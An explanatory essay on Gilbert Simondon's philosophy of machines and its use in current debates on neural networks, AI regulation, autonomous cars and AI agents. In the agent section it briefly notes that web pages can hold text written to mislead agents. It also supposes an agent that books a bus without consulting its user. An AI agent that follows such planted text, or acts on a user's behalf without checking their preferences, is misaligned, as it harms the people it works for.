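# Gilbert Simondon in contemporary debates on AI, machine learning and human–machine relations

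## Simondon's account of machines and how it reached English-language AI research

Gilbert Simondon (1924–1989) was a French philosopher who wrote about machines and about how individual things of any kind come into existence. For most of his life he had few readers outside France. Over roughly the past fifteen years, scholars in philosophy, media theory and the social study of science have taken up his vocabulary and now apply it to neural networks, language models and software agents. Simondon developed his ideas by studying engines, vacuum tubes and turbines. How far they apply to AI depends on what he meant by them and on the indirect route by which they reached English.

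In 1958 Simondon defended two theses, a main one and a complementary one, as French doctoral candidates then had to. The main thesis, *Individuation in Light of Notions of Form and Information*, set out to explain how crystals, organisms, persons and groups become individuals. Simondon wanted to begin from this process, whereas philosophers had usually begun from the finished individual and explained it by indivisible units of substance or by a form imposed on matter. In the complementary thesis, *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects*, Simondon (1958) argued that people treat machines either as useful matter or as robots with hostile intentions (he considered the robot a myth), and that both attitudes come from ignorance of how machines work. As a remedy he proposed a technical culture, meaning a working understanding of machines that schools would teach as widely as literature.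 He thought a child should know what self-regulation is as well as they know a mathematical theorem.

The second book made Simondon's name, but the French scholar Barthélémy (2015) complains in *Life and Technology* that it also led people to see him only as a thinker about technology. Barthélémy reads the two theses together as a long argument with cybernetics, the postwar science of control and communication in animals and machines founded by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Cyberneticians tended to explain living things by technical models. Simondon instead took the living being as the model, which a machine approaches as it develops but never reaches.

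### How a machine develops

Simondon used "technical object" to mean a tool, machine or component considered in terms of how it works and how it develops. He thought an object's use was a poor guide to what it is. In *Genesis of the Technical Object*, the first chapter of his book on machines, he observed that we call both a steam engine and a clock spring "engines", although a spring engine works more like a crossbow than a steam engine. He therefore defined technical objects by their lineage, and he thought that lineages tend to develop from the abstract to the concrete.

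"Abstract" here describes a machine in which each part does one job and ideally doesn't affect the others. In concretization, parts come to do several jobs at once and to support one another. Simondon's best-known example is the air-cooled engine. On early engines, the cooling fins were added to the cylinder head only to shed heat. On later ones, the fins also serve as ribs that stop the head from deforming under the pressure of the gases. Because a ribbed head can be thinner than a smooth one of equal stiffness, it also conducts heat better, so each function improves the other. Some conflict remains, since the best position for a rib is not always the best position for airflow. Simondon called this a residue of abstraction and held that every machine keeps some.

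For Simondon, a machine becomes more concrete when a change redistributes functions among its parts, and added capabilities alone are not enough. He traced this process through several generations of the vacuum tube. In the triode, an early amplifying tube, the control grid and the anode acted together as an unwanted capacitor, which could set the tube oscillating. Engineers put a screen between them. The screen worked only at a voltage between those of its neighbours, and at that voltage it also accelerated the electrons, which helped raise the amplification to about 200. Electrons knocked loose from the anode then began to travel back to the screen, so the engineer Bernard Tellegen added a third grid to stop them. Simondon counted such steps as major improvements. A minor improvement only softens the effects of a conflict. For example, the rotating anode of later X-ray tubes spreads the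 heat of the electron beam around a ring and so permits more power, but it needs a motor and a safety relay, and the anode melts almost at once if the rotation stops. Simondon thought minor improvements can do harm because they hide faults that engineers should remove.

Simondon presented his account as a description of how technology develops rather than a standard for judging it. He claimed that an internal necessity, more than markets or customers, drives machines toward a few stable types. But he also had to admit that the motor car of his day was getting more complicated for reasons of fashion and salesmanship, and that its real advances came from aviation, shipping and trucks. Schmidgen (2012), in *Machine Cinematography*, concludes that Simondon's outlook is "less an internalist than a normative one", a defence of technical value against commercial and social value. That seems right,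 because a theory that can attribute every contrary case to outside interference is hard to refute as history, though it may still be a good way of criticizing a design.

Concretization also changes the relation between a machine and its surroundings. The associated milieu is the part of the surroundings that a machine needs in order to work and that its own operation helps to create. Simondon's example is the Guimbal turbine, a small hydroelectric unit. Generators were usually kept out of the water, but Guimbal put his inside the pipe with the turbine, in a casing full of pressurized oil. The water drives the turbine and cools the generator. The oil lubricates, insulates the windings, carries their heat to the casing and, because it is under pressure, keeps the water out. Such a compact generator would overheat in air. It can exist only in the cooling flow of oil and water that its own installation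 and operation create, so Guimbal had to reason from surroundings that did not exist yet.

Simondon used this notion to separate three levels of technical reality. A technical individual is a machine with its own associated milieu, such as the turbine. An element is a component without one, such as a spring or a blade. Elements can move from one machine to another, carrying what he called technicity, the way of functioning that an object embodies and that new objects can inherit. (He also used the word more broadly, in a chapter that appeared in English in 2011, for one of two basic phases of the relation between human beings and the world.) An ensemble is a group of machines that work together without a common milieu, as in a laboratory, where the staff may have to prevent one instrument from disturbing another. Heredia (2024), in *Discusiones simondonianas entre las tecnologías digitales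 y lo transindividual*, warns against reading the levels as a historical sequence, because a craftsman's workshop was already an ensemble, with people in the place that machines later took.

Simondon used the word hypertely for excessive adaptation, in which an object is so narrowly specialized that it no longer works properly when conditions change. For example, an electric clock timed by the 60-hertz American mains keeps bad time on the 50-hertz French supply. In the essay *Culture and technics* (1965), he extended the word to farming, where breeders and gardeners produce enormous fruits and double flowers on plants that can no longer manage without a human technician.

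A machine is partly protected from this fate by its margin of indeterminacy, the part of its operation that its construction leaves open for outside signals to determine. An open machine has such a margin, whereas a purely automatic one can only repeat a fixed operation. Simondon's example was the calculating machine of the 1950s. Its circuits allowed many different connections, so a programmer could set the same machine to extract cube roots or to translate a simple text with a small vocabulary. He ranked open machines above automatic ones, and much of his argument about robots depends on that ranking.

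### Individuation and the crystal

The standard example for the other thesis is simpler. A supersaturated solution holds more dissolved material than it could at equilibrium. It can stay liquid for a long time, but it is metastable, meaning stable only until something disturbs it. When a tiny seed crystal is added, the material begins to settle on it in an ordered layer. Each layer serves as the pattern for the next, and the crystal grows outward until the surplus is used up.

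Individuation is the whole process in which an individual and its surroundings take shape together, as when a crystal forms and depletes the supersaturated liquid around it. The preindividual is the unresolved potential that comes before, which in this example is the energy stored in the liquid. Epoché Magazine's *Gilbert Simondon and the Process of Individuation* explains that Simondon needed this concept because he thought unity and identity result from individuation, so its source cannot already have them. Transduction is the step-by-step spread of structure through a domain, in which each formed region shapes the one next to it. Simondon also applied the term to perception, thought and social change, and critics may fairly ask whether one word can cover so much.

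Simondon uses "information" to mean what the seed supplies, which triggers a new structure in a system that holds unresolved tensions. The engineer Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication instead measures information by how improbable a message is and leaves aside its effect on the receiver. For Simondon, the receiver's state is essential. The same seed dropped into a weak solution dissolves, so it provides no information. Data in a file are therefore not yet information in his sense.

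A living being continues to individuate throughout its life, whereas a crystal grows only at its edge and its interior is finished. Barthélémy offers this continuing individuation as a first definition of life on Simondon's terms. People also keep some preindividual potential that they cannot resolve alone. When they resolve it together, in shared meanings and emotions, they form what Simondon called a transindividual relation. Much later commentary relies on a passage at the end of his book on machines, where he describes the technical object as the "support and symbol" of this relation, since a person who understands an invention takes part in the inventor's thinking.

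### The route into English

For decades, little of Simondon's work was available in English. In 1980 Ninian Mellamphy produced a typescript translation of part of *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* at the University of Western Ontario, and Schmidgen was still quoting from it, with corrections, in 2012. The main thesis was also hard to obtain in French. Its first part came out in 1964, the second in 1989, and a single volume containing both only in 2005. The philosopher Brian Massumi tried to arrange an English translation and failed, as the interviewers recall in De Boever, Murray and Roffe (2012), *‘Technical Mentality’ Revisited*. Adkins (2007), in *Simondon and the Physico-Biological Genesis of the Individual*, posted a translation of the opening of the main thesis on a blog, and Adkins's translation of the whole book came out in 2020.

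Shorter pieces appeared in English in journals between 2009 and 2012: "Technical Mentality" and "The Position of the Problem of Ontogenesis" in 2009, "The Essence of Technicity" in 2011 and "Techno-Aesthetics" in 2012. These started a discussion, but de Vries, Feenberg and De Boever's *Book Symposium on The Philosophy of Simondon*, written shortly afterwards, still describes only renewed interest in a thinker who had almost disappeared. The complete books followed, with Cécile Malaspina and John Rogove's translation of *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* in 2017 and Taylor Adkins's translation of *Individuation in Light of Notions of Form and Information* in 2020. *Imagination and Invention*, a lecture course of 1965–66 in which Simondon treated made objects as carriers of images and feelings, came out in English in 2022.

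In the meantime most people had met Simondon through somebody else, and what they met varied.

- Gilles Deleuze, the French philosopher, passed on the preindividual, the idea of a field of tensions from which individuals emerge, and built it into *Difference and Repetition* (1968).
- Bernard Stiegler put concretization at the centre and joined it to a theory of technical memory, in which writing, recordings and now digital records come before individual and collective life and condition it.
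- Muriel Combes, in a study of 1999 that appeared in English in 2013, passed on the transindividual as a political idea and moved attention from single machines to networks.
- Mark Hansen used the preindividual to describe sensors and computing devices that act on experience below the level of awareness.
- Yuk Hui carried the question of a "mode of existence" over to digital objects.
- Simon Mills treated software platforms as technical individuals whose associated milieu is the social life of their users.

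These readers disagree. Combes rejected Stiegler's claim that technology has its own individuation, which shapes people from outside, and Mills later accused Stiegler of betraying Simondon by reducing the relation between humans and technology to a story about memory. Heredia, who reconstructs the dispute, notes that "technical individuation" in Stiegler's sense does not appear in Simondon and that "transindividuation" is Stiegler's word. A paper on AI that credits Simondon with either is probably drawing on Stiegler.

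### The Milan panel and a caution

By 2025 there was enough work on Simondon and AI to fill two conference sessions. The panel "Simondon and AI" met on 11 June at the STS Italia (science and technology studies) conference at the Politecnico di Milano. Its call for papers, Iapaolo, Aires and Rella's *Simondon and AI*, tied the event to the centenary of Simondon's birth. The programme listed thirteen papers, and speakers gave eleven, according to the convenors' later report, Iapaolo, Aires and Rella (2026), *AI after Simondon*. Their subjects included language models, self-driving cars, synthetic voices, agents and the teaching of AI in schools. The panel was small and its speakers came mostly from the humanities and social sciences, so it is much stronger evidence of interest among people who study AI than among those who build it. Still, ten years earlier Hui and Erich Hörl had introduced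 Barthélémy's book by remarking how few of Simondon's works existed in English.

Two of the Milan papers were historical, and both bear on the others. Isabella Consolati returned to Simondon's reading of cybernetics. Simondon credited cybernetics with the first inductive study of technical objects, but objected that its founders had treated automata as a separate species of machine and had assumed from the start that self-regulating devices and living beings are the same kind of thing. Consolati focuses on a further claim, that cybernetics allowed technology to be presented for the first time as a science of the social order. Consolati asked the panel whether AI marks another such threshold or continues the cybernetic one.

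Freya Häberlein placed Simondon in another debate of the same period, over whether machines could reproduce human perception. Gestalt psychologists held that perception grasps organized wholes, and their side argued at the 1948 Hixon Symposium that no machine could do this. The cyberneticians replied that one could. On Häberlein's account, Simondon accepted neither position, because he thought wholly automatic thinking was a myth but also refused to treat the Gestalt school's "good form" as a stable absolute beyond the reach of science. Häberlein also notes that he does not explicitly address artificial neural networks, the trained systems of simple connected units from which present-day AI descends.

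Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, presented the perceptron, an early trainable network, to the American press in July 1958, the year of Simondon's two theses. According to Barthélémy, Simondon had completed the main work on them in 1957, so the perceptron's absence from them does not show what he would have thought of it. Iapaolo and colleagues concluded that anyone who applies his ideas to current AI must check where the parallels hold. Present-day accounts of what Simondon thought about machines that learn are inferences from what he wrote about engines, tubes, regulators and the programmable calculators of the 1950s.

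## Neural networks: concretization, training and the associated milieu

A neural network is a large formula that uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. Whether a trained network is a technical individual in Simondon's sense depends on how far its parts work as one system and whether it has an associated milieu, the surroundings that a machine needs and helps to create. But most scholars who apply Simondon to neural networks start with how a network comes about.

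A simple example of training is a network with one weight, y = wx, whose designers want it to output 4 when the input is 2. The weight starts at 0, so the output is 0 and the squared error is (0 − 4)² = 16. The gradient, the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes, is 2 × (0 − 4) × 2 = −16. It is negative, so a larger weight would reduce the error. The training program multiplies the gradient by a small learning rate, here 0.1, and subtracts the result from the weight, which becomes 0 + 1.6 = 1.6. The network now outputs 3.2, and the squared error is 0.64. A second step raises the weight to 1.92, and further steps bring it closer to 2. Large networks are trained the same way, with billions of weights and many examples.

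Susana Aires, one of the convenors of the Milan panel, regards training as individuation in Simondon's sense. In a talk at a Lisbon conference (abstract in CFUL, 2024), Aires objected to the claim that a model equals its data. On this view, the model emerges from an encounter between data and an architecture, meaning the layout of the formula. For example, training on the pair "2 gives 4" would bring a to 2 in the formula y = ax, and b to 2 in the formula y = x + b. Given the input 3, the first network outputs 6 and the second outputs 5.

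The example also helps with Simondon's notion of information, which depends on the state of the receiver. When the weight is 0, the training pair moves it by 1.6. When the weight is already 2, the gradient is zero and the same pair changes nothing. For this reason Blanco (2024), in *Los modos de existencia de los objetos computacionales*, considers Simondon's notion better suited to training data than Shannon's, which works out improbabilities from a code that already exists. Blanco adds that somebody would still have to develop it mathematically. (The translator Cécile Malaspina denies that training data are information in his sense.)

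The comparison with a growing crystal is weaker. A supersaturated solution contains the surplus that drives its own crystallization, but y = wx contains neither the target nor the measure of error. The designers supply both, along with a suitable learning rate. At a rate of 0.3, the weight would jump to 4.8 and then swing further from 2 at every step. *A fuzzy process of individuation* (2018) quotes a passage in which Simondon allows that a machine can adapt to its milieu but reserves the invention of new internal structures for living beings. One weight moving from 0 to 2 is plainly adaptation. Large networks are a harder case, because in training they form internal features that nobody designed, such as detectors for edges in images. That looks like more than Simondon expected of a machine, even though the designers still fix the layout in which these features can form.

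### From the training run to the AI Act

In *Futurity as Infrastructure*, a 2025 workshop paper, Coté and Aires extended this account from training to the whole life of an AI system. They distinguish three phases. In the preindividual phase, the data, architecture, training objective and parameters exist as unstructured potential. In the individuation phase, training, tuning and integration into a larger system make these components cohere. In the third phase, the individuated system is used in an application, but it remains provisional because engineers can retrain it or transfer it to new tasks. They give the example of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that has been used to train many image models and so contributes its technicity to each.

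"Preindividual" is an awkward word for such a collection. Simondon used it for what comes before unity and identity, but people had already sorted ImageNet's photographs into named categories. The first phase might be better described as a stock of finished components whose uses nobody has exhausted.

The case study follows data through Google's tools for app developers. Firebase, software inside a mobile app, records what the user does, such as logging a workout or dismissing a notification, along with the time and place. The records then take two routes. On the slow route, a database called BigQuery cleans and stores them, TensorFlow Extended trains a general model on data from all users, and Vertex AI deploys it. On the fast route, other programs turn new events into "features", such as how recently the user was active, and put them in a feature store. At the next interaction, the model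 uses its weights and the latest features to make a prediction before the user acts. Firebase records the response, which updates the features almost at once and is later used for retraining.

Google can reuse these data without using them up and can deny others access to them. Coté and Aires call the resulting loop "futurity" because predictions based on past behaviour steer future behaviour, which generates more data and revenue.

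The two routes change different things, though. Suppose the one-weight network has settled at w = 2 and the feature store changes a user's feature from 2 to 3. The output rises from 4 to 6, but the network is unchanged, because only retraining alters its weight. Much of the continual becoming in this case study therefore occurs in the system around the network, and an auditor would need different records to follow each kind of change.

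Coté and Aires argue that the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, regulates AI systems as if they were static. In their view, Articles 9 and 10, on risk management and data governance, rely on checks made before a product reaches the market, although the product keeps changing afterwards. They also argue that the Act has no means of addressing how large platforms accumulate value from their users. In a footnote, they concede that Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, and that Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". They fear that the monitoring will become a formality and that ordinary continued learning will escape reassessment. This complaint is narrower than the one in the main text and more convincing.

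They propose several remedies:

- Audits over a system's whole life, with a record of how its outputs change and which data or interactions changed them.
- Disclosure of how clicks and dismissals feed into updates, who benefits, and which sources contributed to which outputs.
- A right for individuals to contest or opt out of the repeated reuse of their behavioural data.
- A duty on providers to report how much of a model's performance comes from data gathered after deployment, and who controls each part of the pipeline.
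- A windfall tax to pay for public AI capacity or a shared data commons, to which large providers would also have to contribute material derived from their models and data.

Coté and Aires grant that this may sound utopian. The audits follow from their account of systems that keep changing, but the tax rests on an economic argument about who can exclude whom from data, which doesn't depend on Simondon. For the commons they want to use the "data altruism" provisions of the EU's Data Governance Act, but those concern voluntary sharing, so compulsory contributions would need new law. Tracing outputs to sources would be technically hard because each weight in a large network is the sum of very many small corrections from different examples. The case study shows only how data can circulate and doesn't estimate how much a model gains from the loop, which is the figure the reporting duty is meant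 to obtain.

### Is a trained network concrete?

The argument that training produces a concrete object can be put like this:

Premise 1: A machine is concrete to the degree that its parts share functions and depend on one another.

Premise 2: In a trained network each weight contributes to many outputs, and its right value depends on the other weights.

Conclusion: A trained network is concrete to a high degree.

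The second premise is sound. Suppose a network has two weights in a row, so that y = w₂w₁x, and both start at 1. It is trained on the same pair with a learning rate of 0.05. Each gradient is −8, so each weight rises to 1.4 and the output becomes 1.4 × 1.4 × 2 = 3.92. The network now almost doubles its input, although each weight multiplies by only 1.4.

It is less clear that weights support one another as the fins and cylinder head of Simondon's engine do. Sharing a weight between answers can also damage what the network has already learned. If the designers of the one-weight network then train it on the pair "1 gives 3", the weight moves to 3 and the old answer of 4 becomes 6. Larger networks have more capacity, but they too can lose an earlier skill while learning a new one, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Simondon would probably have counted this as a residue of abstraction,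 which lowers the degree of concreteness without refuting the conclusion.

Hardware is a more serious difficulty. In the Guimbal turbine, the same water drives the machine and cools it. A network usually runs on general-purpose chips that would run other software just as well, and the fans or pumps that cool the chips play no part in the calculation. Physically, this is an abstract arrangement in which each part has its own job. A defender can reasonably answer that the network is the pattern of weights and the chip only carries it, but this means giving up Simondon's usual method of looking at heat, currents and materials.

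Some critics would add that a network depends on training from outside. This seems to me the weaker objection, since engineers also designed the turbine, and Simondon never required a machine to build itself. Dependence during operation would matter more. But the need for training does count against the stronger claim that a network individuates itself.

Blanco starts from programming practice. Under a rule called separation of concerns, programmers isolate each function in its own module so that they can understand it and find errors. By that standard, good software develops in the opposite direction to Simondon's engine. Blanco nevertheless thinks a theory of concretization for software is feasible, and Ziyuan Meng and Jon Burmeister have applied the concept to cybersecurity in a journal issue introduced by Klumbytė and Draude's *Prospects for a New Materialist Informatics*. Blanco considers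 machine learning low in technicity because its representations are opaque, its programs cannot explicitly manipulate their own code, and their parts combine poorly.

The merging of functions that makes a neural network look concrete also makes it opaque. Simondon's own examples were not opaque in this way, since an engineer who understood the Guimbal turbine could explain what the oil did and why. His technical elements also carried their technicity from one machine to another, whereas a single weight copied into another network carries none. Datasets, architectures and whole pretrained models do transfer, so they are better candidates for elements. "Concretized" therefore describes the relations among the weights fairly well but is a poor description of the rest of the machine.

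### Whether computers are technical objects at all

Blanco also raises a doubt that would affect every argument so far, about whether computers form one lineage or several. A present-day computer shares no component with one from fifty years ago, and even a bit has a different physical form in memory than on a disk. Yet both computers follow the same scheme of memory and processor, which the mathematician John von Neumann described in the 1940s. The answer depends on whether one looks at the circuits or at the scheme.

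Software makes it harder to apply Simondon's three levels of element, individual and ensemble. Blanco reports that Coline Ferrarato identifies elements with functions, individuals with programs and ensembles with platforms or networks. Bernhard Rieder instead treats algorithmic techniques as the elements, such as recursion, in which a procedure calls itself. But recursion can be a component of one program and the organizing plan of another, and any program can serve as data for a further program. In training, for example, one program takes in data and produces a second program, the classifier. Blanco suggests replacing the fixed levels with the idea of technical environments in which operations transform structures.

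This is a good reason to specify which level one is discussing, but I doubt that it disqualifies the category. Simondon, too, moved between a tube, an amplifier and a laboratory. He defined objects by how they work and develop, and we can ask how a program works and develops. With programs, though, we can't assume that a thing is permanently an element or an individual.

### Candidates for the associated milieu

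Somebody also has to say what a network's associated milieu is, and the answers range from libraries to whole cities.

Language models train on traces of human reading and writing, but Elizabeth de Freitas argues in *Technics and Text* that their mimicry is "not adequately concretized in the associated milieu of their sense making". It lacks the marginal notes that nobody has digitized and the tempo and breath with which different people read the same text. A model also treats every text as material for use. De Freitas adds that it responds to every question, which is no longer accurate, since current models refuse some requests.

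The missing marginalia show that the written record is incomplete, but a milieu need not contain everything that matters to human readers. Simondon's turbine suggests a stricter test, which is whether the object can work without its milieu. The turbine would overheat out of the water, but a trained language model keeps working if its training texts are deleted. To run, it needs electricity, a computer and a prompt. The written record is closer to the material from which engineers make the model. It does meet the other half of Simondon's definition, that the object also shapes its milieu, because models now add text to the record from which later models will learn.

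De Freitas expects this relationship to lead to maladaptation as ever larger networks take more computing power, scraped websites and lithium. A maladapted technology damages the surroundings it depends on, and its makers keep adjusting a machine that can no longer change its purpose. De Freitas's remedy is to recover the "open machine" inside the bloated one, beginning with its basic element, the artificial neural network. Voss criticizes Simondon for neglecting economic forces, and De Freitas replies that one can study the algorithm and the industry together. The warning about resources is reasonable. The claim of lost flexibility is harder to accept, because general language models have taken on far more tasks than the narrow programs before them, and Simondon's word for excessive adaptation, hypertely, referred to narrowness.

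Diego Vicentin made a related proposal at the Milan panel, whose abstracts Iapaolo and colleagues collected. He compares the "deep" in deep learning, which refers to the number of layers in a network, with Simondon's *technologie approfondie*, or in-depth technology, from two short texts written in 1953 and 1983. Depth in Simondon's sense comes from understanding a technique thoroughly enough to find its ethics and restore its full potential through invention. Vicentin wants to examine the architecture and operations of particular networks along with their political economy, and argues that real depth would require overcoming an "ethics of destruction" with colonial origins. This goes well beyond Simondon, who expected a good deal from technical understanding alone.

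Vilalta takes a much wider view of the milieu in *Máquinas transindividuais*, a 2025 article in the Brazilian journal *Dialectus*. Vilalta builds on a group of Latin American scholars who rework Simondon's element, individual and ensemble as data, algorithms and platforms. In the workshop people carried the tools, and in the factory machines did. Now algorithms connect devices, data and human activity, and platforms take the place of the factory. Generative AI goes further by processing the intelligence already present in social relations. Vilalta concludes that AI is now a sociotechnical ensemble rather than a technical individual, and that its associated milieu is the whole of culture and social life.

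Other members of the group have reservations. Blanco points out that data are not parts of an algorithm the way elements are parts of a machine, because only patterns drawn from them remain after training. In the small example, the pair "2 gives 4" appears nowhere in y = 2x. Vilalta accepts that the two triads don't match term by term. The larger problem is that society now appears as both the ensemble and its milieu. Simondon introduced the milieu to explain how a particular machine depends on particular surroundings, and a milieu that includes everything cannot do that. The platform in the Google case study is a more useful candidate for the milieu because it is limited. While it runs, the deployed model draws on the feature store, and its own predictions help produce the next features.

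*Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) takes a middle position on language models. It holds that a reply gets its meaning from an arrangement of people, AI systems, bodies of text and devices, and that a model's relation to an associated milieu is part of how it functions. But it warns that not every exchange with a model is individuation in Simondon's strict sense.

The city around a self-driving car comes closest to the turbine. In his contribution to the Milan panel, Fabio Iapaolo coined "techni(city)" for a relation in which the street conditions what the car can do and the car's operation changes the street. Iapaolo and colleagues describe how perception, decisions and responsibility are spread across sensors, infrastructure, regulations and other road users. The car depends on the street whenever it drives, but whether it also helps to create its surroundings varies from place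 to place. Where a city changes its rules or road layout to suit such cars, and they then work better, the street is an associated milieu. Where the car drives on existing roads without such changes, the street is only an environment, as it is for any other car. In either case, the technical individual would be the vehicle with its sensors, brakes and software, and the neural network would be one component of it.

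### The purple pixel

In a paper for the same panel, Raffaele Buono tests another of Simondon's terms, transduction, in which each newly structured region shapes the next. Buono spent 18 months as an ethnographer in a robotics, AI and neuroscience laboratory that builds robots intended to imitate human communication. Some of the laboratory's models were variational autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses each input into a few numbers, called a code, and a decoder rebuilds the input from them. Training penalizes both poor copies and codes that lie too far from a common centre. The space of possible codes is the latent space, where similar inputs usually lie close together.

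Buono asks what happens to a purple pixel in a simplified experiment with red and blue ones. If the code is a single number, with reds near −1 and blues near +1, the encoder has to give purple a code too, perhaps around 0, and the decoder produces some mixture or a near match, all without any change to the model. A person who had known only red and blue might realize on seeing purple that the two colours belong to one range, and would then see both differently. Simondon described perception as this kind of discovery, in which a new meaning unites earlier points of view. According to Buono, whose abstract Iapaolo and colleagues printed, the model instead flattens the difference and fits it into its existing arrangement.

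Buono's doubt is justified for a model with fixed weights. Transduction would require the purple pixel to restructure its surroundings, whereas here it only receives a position in them. If the laboratory resumed training with purple pixels included, the codes for red and blue might also shift, and each update would start from the result of the last, which is nearer to transduction. But the layout and the objective would stay the same, and Buono compares such behaviour to what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called ultrastability, in which a system resets its own parameters until it is back within fixed limits. The experiment is also very small. A large model trained on pictures and text already represents purple and the colour wheel, so a fair test would need something as new to that model as purple was to this one.

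Jacqueline Bellon is more hopeful about latent space. In an abstract published by CFUL, Bellon treats it as the ground of potential from which a generative model's outputs emerge, "or rather, get chosen". The correction matters because choosing among positions that training has already laid out is different from resolving a tension by forming a new structure. In a passage that de Freitas quotes, Simondon held that there is "no true virtuality in a machine", because a machine cannot recast its own forms to solve a problem.

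Others use "transduction" more loosely. *What the edge tells the cloud* applies it to federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their raw data, and presents it as a metaphor or analogy. The fit is only partial, because in the usual form of federated learning a central server averages the devices' updates, and a crystal has no such centre. Engineers also use "sequence transduction" for any conversion of one sequence into another, such as a sentence into its translation, without implying anything about individuation.

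In the later *Towards a mechanological and transductive anthropology*, Buono and Coupaye propose transduction as a method for ethnographers, who would follow signals through a machine and record how their own concepts of perception and knowledge change along the way. Because transduction is a method here, the term no longer has to describe the autoencoder accurately.

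## Simondon's argument against the autonomous robot, applied to AI

Simondon's best-known claim about machines is that the robot does not exist. By "robot" he meant an artificial double of a human being, with a will of its own and perhaps a grudge. His argument, in the introduction to his 1958 book on machines, runs roughly as follows:

1. People hold two incompatible attitudes to machines. They treat them as assemblies of matter that have a use but no meaning, and they also fear them as robots that might rebel.
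2. The contradiction comes from a mistake about automatism. People assume that a machine is more perfect the more automatic it is, and imagine that more automatism would eventually join all machines into one.
3. But automatism is a fairly low degree of technical perfection, because engineers who make a machine automatic have to give up many of its possible functions and uses.
4. Technical perfection lies in a margin of indeterminacy, which makes a machine sensitive to information from outside.
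5. Open machines of this kind need human beings to interpret and coordinate them.

Conclusion: Technical progress does not lead towards the self-sufficient robot, which is no more a machine than a statue is a living being.

Simondon thought the two attitudes in the first premise reinforce each other, since people who fear a machine revolt talk of putting machines at the service of man, as if enslaving them would prevent it. A recent example is "clanker", an insult for robots and AI that became popular in 2025. *Have We Enslaved the Machines?* (Liljenberg, 2026) describes a video whose maker pretends to whip a chatbot while it answers what seems to be a homework question. Liljenberg points out that people who use the insult grant the machine the personhood it would need to be a slave.

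The argument works better against the idea that ever more automation would produce a robot than against the idea that a machine could have a will. Premises 3 and 4 concern what makes a machine good, so they don't show that a machine with a will is impossible. For that, Simondon relied on comparisons with statues and paintings, whose figures no educated person thinks have intentions. But unlike painted figures, machines act, and some now reply to people.

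### Is an AI agent automatic or open?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a browser or an email account. It carries out an instruction in a series of steps and reads the result of each before choosing the next. If someone asks an agent to book the cheapest train from Paris to Lyon on Friday, it might open a timetable, find a notice of a strike, look up buses instead and book one.

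By the fourth premise, the agent is a very open machine. The user's sentence narrows its margin much as the programmer's settings did for Simondon's calculator, but over a far wider range of tasks, and the strike notice then changes what the agent does. The agent is also automatic in the everyday sense, because it booked a coach without asking anyone. Simondon used "automatic" to mean repeating a fixed operation, which is usually what simple machines do when they work unsupervised. An agent can work unsupervised without repeating a fixed operation, so it can be both more open than older machines and, in the everyday sense, more automatic.

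It is more useful to ask what the agent is open to. While it worked, it took in information from the railway's website but not from its user, who might have preferred a train on Saturday. An agent that paused to ask would be closer to what Simondon had in mind. Openness also carries a risk that his introduction does not mention. A web page can contain text written to mislead agents, and the sensitivity that lets an agent learn of a strike also lets it take in that text.

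Two papers at the Milan panel, whose abstracts Iapaolo and colleagues collected, treat current AI as open in Simondon's sense. Matt Ratto and Sarah Gram describe generative AI as an "open machine" that people can intervene in and transform. This description fits models that users can download and retrain, but it fits less well for models behind a company's interface, which users can instruct but not alter. Tyler Reigeluth finds a growing margin of indeterminacy in AI systems, partly because their behaviour is hard to predict. Unpredictability is a poor measure of that margin, though. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so their replies vary, but the throws of a die also vary even though a die receives no information. Reigeluth argues more persuasively that AI systems do not work by themselves, since they need energy, maintenance and people who decide what counts as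 an error.

### Describing AI without a human double

Yuk Hui, whose work on digital objects draws on Simondon, applied the argument to the reception of ChatGPT. *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines* (Hui, 2023) argues that optimists and pessimists both wrongly assume that machines are meant to imitate human beings. Some people try to prove that a machine can do the work of Bach, others ask which jobs are safe, and the technology industry keeps announcing the end of various occupations. Hui traces the panic to a change that Simondon described. Artisans stood at the centre of production and supplied the intelligence that their tools lacked. Information machines then took over much of the organizing, but people still think of themselves as the centre, so each new machine seems to be taking their place. Hui proposes suspending the stereotype of machines as imitators of humans, rather than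 AI development, and treating machines as prostheses that help their users realize their potential.

The stereotype explains only some of the panic, because a machine can replace people without resembling them. Simondon himself wrote that machines take people's place because people carrying tools had been doing a machine's job. The workers who destroyed automatic looms in the nineteenth century faced real competition from them, although a loom looks nothing like a weaver.

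Hui also criticizes sceptics about AI. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room and answering Chinese messages by following rules written in English. His answers might be perfect, yet he would understand no Chinese. Hui objects that the example assumes a machine in which one cause simply follows another, as in a clock, whereas current machines are recursive, meaning that their results return as inputs. Language models do work this way, because they add each word they generate to the text from which they calculate the next. But recursion does not answer Searle, because his rule book could contain loops as well. Hui mentions that recursive functions are equivalent to Turing machines, which implies that a patient enough person could follow the rules for any such calculation by hand. Hui has a better point, taken from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, that a machine's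 signs might have a nonhuman kind of meaning.

Simondon blamed the robot myth on ignorance and resentment. In a paper for the Milan panel, Juho Rantala suggests that it has deeper causes. Rantala regards anthropomorphism as a special case of a tendency to find social life in inanimate things, which is partly automatic and may be partly genetic. This tendency works on what Simondon called images, anticipations that precede and shape perception. Stories and myths strengthen it. If Rantala is right, people who know exactly how a language model works may still perceive it as a person, so a technical culture would have to teach them about this tendency as well as about machines.

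A voice makes the impression stronger. Francesco Bentivegna, on the same panel, begins with prosopopoeia, the rhetorical device of giving a voice to something that has none, and links it to a "godification" of AI. Bentivegna looks to performance art for another approach, in which people speak *with* a machine without taking its voice as proof that somebody is inside. Iapaolo and colleagues report that Bentivegna places synthetic voice at the preindividual stage. This is hard to reconcile with a speech system that engineers have already built and trained.

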